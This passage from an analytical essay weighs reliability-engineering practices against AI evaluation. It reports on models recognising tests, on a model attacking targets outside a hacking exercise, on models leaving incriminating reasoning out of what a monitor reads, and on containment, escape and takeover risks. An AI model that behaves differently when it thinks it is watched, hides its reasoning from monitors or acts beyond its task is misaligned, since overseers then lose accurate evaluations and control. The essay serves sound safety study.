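The works on safety regulation are the most relevant to reactors and aircraft, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic. One would require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. Another recommends deciding beforehand which events count as reportable incidents. The optimism seems more justified for incident reports than for thresholds, because a regulator can collect reports without understanding a model, but a developer needs trustworthy failure rates to show that a risk is below a numerical limit.

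### Models that recognise a test

A control rod moves the same way whether engineers are testing it or trying to stop a runaway reactor. People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Some AI models also show signs of recognising tests, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the request seemed to come from a genuine need. A transcript scored higher when more of the answers pointed to a test.

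The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

These figures measure what models can identify when asked, which may be more than they identify unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit, but this holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic.

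More realistic simulations can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AISI's staff had given the real assistant and repeated them in the simulation. They then showed models a simulated transcript beside a real one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

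The same models could still recognise AISI's tests for sabotage, which gave them chances to undermine safety research inside an imaginary AI company. The tests found no sabotage. Souly and colleagues think some recognition may be unavoidable, because developers want to test models in dangerous situations where companies do not yet use them. A model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect that such a situation is a test.

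### How often models mention it

Researchers also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception. It also reports a simulation by OpenAI in which models repeated the last step of coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given earlier models.

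| Test | Model | How often the model mentioned a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, work at an AI company | Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7%, or 17.1% with written reasoning |
| AISI, work at an AI company | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5%, or 36.3% with written reasoning |
| Apollo, deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo, deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
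| OpenAI, simulated coding | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The rate was 0.76 percent in the original coding traffic, which came from a mix of models. Anthropic has also reported that such suspicions appear significantly more often in output from Claude Sonnet 5 than in output from the company's earlier models.

Apollo concluded that, given Astra's high rate and the short time for testing, the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence" about its alignment, meaning whether it has the aims its developers intended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

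The rate depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it. Outsiders who see only a summary of a model's reasoning may miss more. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 showed clear awareness in 5.1 percent of its full reasoning but only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

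### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, with at most a small effect on the answers. In other experiments, changing the internal activity linked to recognising a test altered safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

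Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the activity made the model modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises a harmful request, in which case it would do the same with real users.

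To see how much test recognition could distort a result, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 out of 100 tasks that it classifies as real, and in none that it classifies as possible tests.

| Tests it recognises | Real tasks it mistakes for tests | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% | 1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

The middle row roughly matches the best score that Li and colleagues measured, 0.89. In that case, a developer would underestimate the problem by a factor of four, and running a million tests instead of a thousand would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. With 99 percent recognition, the factor rises to 99. Real models probably behave less neatly than this example, but developers do not know how large the difference is.

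Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it might have held back from attacking real targets. But AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorized actions.

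OpenAI's coding simulation avoids some of these problems because its tasks came from real work. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned a test. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect what Astra left out of its reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it needs ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

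### Practices that need little understanding

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) explains that reliability engineering combines statistics with work such as investigating incidents and near misses. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) Engineers can do some of this work, and use several of the remedies from earlier accidents, without knowing exactly why a system fails.

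| Practice | Precedent | Use with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recording assumptions | The trail of evidence the NTSB wanted for the 787 battery | State that a result counts only if the model behaves the same in real use, and report how recognisable the test was |
| Reporting incidents | INPO's warnings to other plants | Agree beforehand which events developers must report |
| Containment | The 787's steel enclosure | Isolate the model and limit what it can reach |
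| Limits on use | The ban on running RBMKs steadily below 700 megawatts | Allow only tasks like those in the tests |
| Reversible deployment | The A320's return to earlier software | Start with a few users and keep the previous model ready |

Troynikov, replying to Byrnes, suggested focusing on the physical resources an AI needs. Engineers may be unable to predict what a model will do, but they can limit its computing power and electricity. His example was an isolated switch that cuts power to a data centre. Engineers could test such a switch thoroughly, though someone would still have to notice the danger and use the switch in time.

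A company can reverse a deployment only while it controls every copy of the model. If it publishes the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep using the old version, as if airlines could ignore a recall.

Containing an AI model also differs from containing a battery because the model might try to escape. Boeing needed to know how much heat and pressure eight cells could produce. An AI developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and gets it mainly from tests that the model might recognise or deliberately fail. The isolation failures of 2026 show that containment is already a practical problem. Incident reporting has a different weakness, because people can learn from an accident only if they survive it. If Byrnes is right that a sufficiently capable AI could seize power permanently, its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

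These objections show that the practices would not be enough for such an AI, but they are much weaker as arguments against using the practices now, when developers can still stop a model that misbehaves. Reports of near misses could also show whether containment is getting harder as models improve.

### Practices that need much more

Engineers can predict a failure rate from tests only if the tests represent real use and the system stays the same afterwards. With AI models, they also need to know that the test itself did not change the model's behaviour. To claim that safeguards are independent, they need to understand what could make several of them fail together.

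A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that if 99.9 percent of AI systems behaved well, developers could combine them into a more reliable system. Suppose three AI monitors vote on whether an action is safe, and each misjudges one dangerous action in 1,000. The beta-factor model gives the chance that at least two misjudge the same dangerous action.

| Share of each monitor's errors common to all three | A majority is wrong about |
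|---|---|
| None | One dangerous action in 333,000 |
| 5 percent | One in 19,000 |
| All | One in 1,000 |

Three copies of the same model could be close to the last row because they had the same training. Developers would have to remeasure the proportion of shared errors for each new combination of models.

Giving up on numbers altogether would be a mistake. Without them, nobody can say how much protection a safeguard adds or whether a model is safe enough to release, and a company under commercial pressure may judge too generously. Developers can also count common failures in real use without understanding their cause, and use the counts to compare models or check whether a change has helped.

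Counting works much less well for rare failures. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged nothing at the highest severity level, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor would have caught every case and the simulation matched real use perfectly, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that Astra misbehaves this way in fewer than about one task in 18,000. If people gave the model 10 million such tasks a day, there could still be up to about 550 cases daily.
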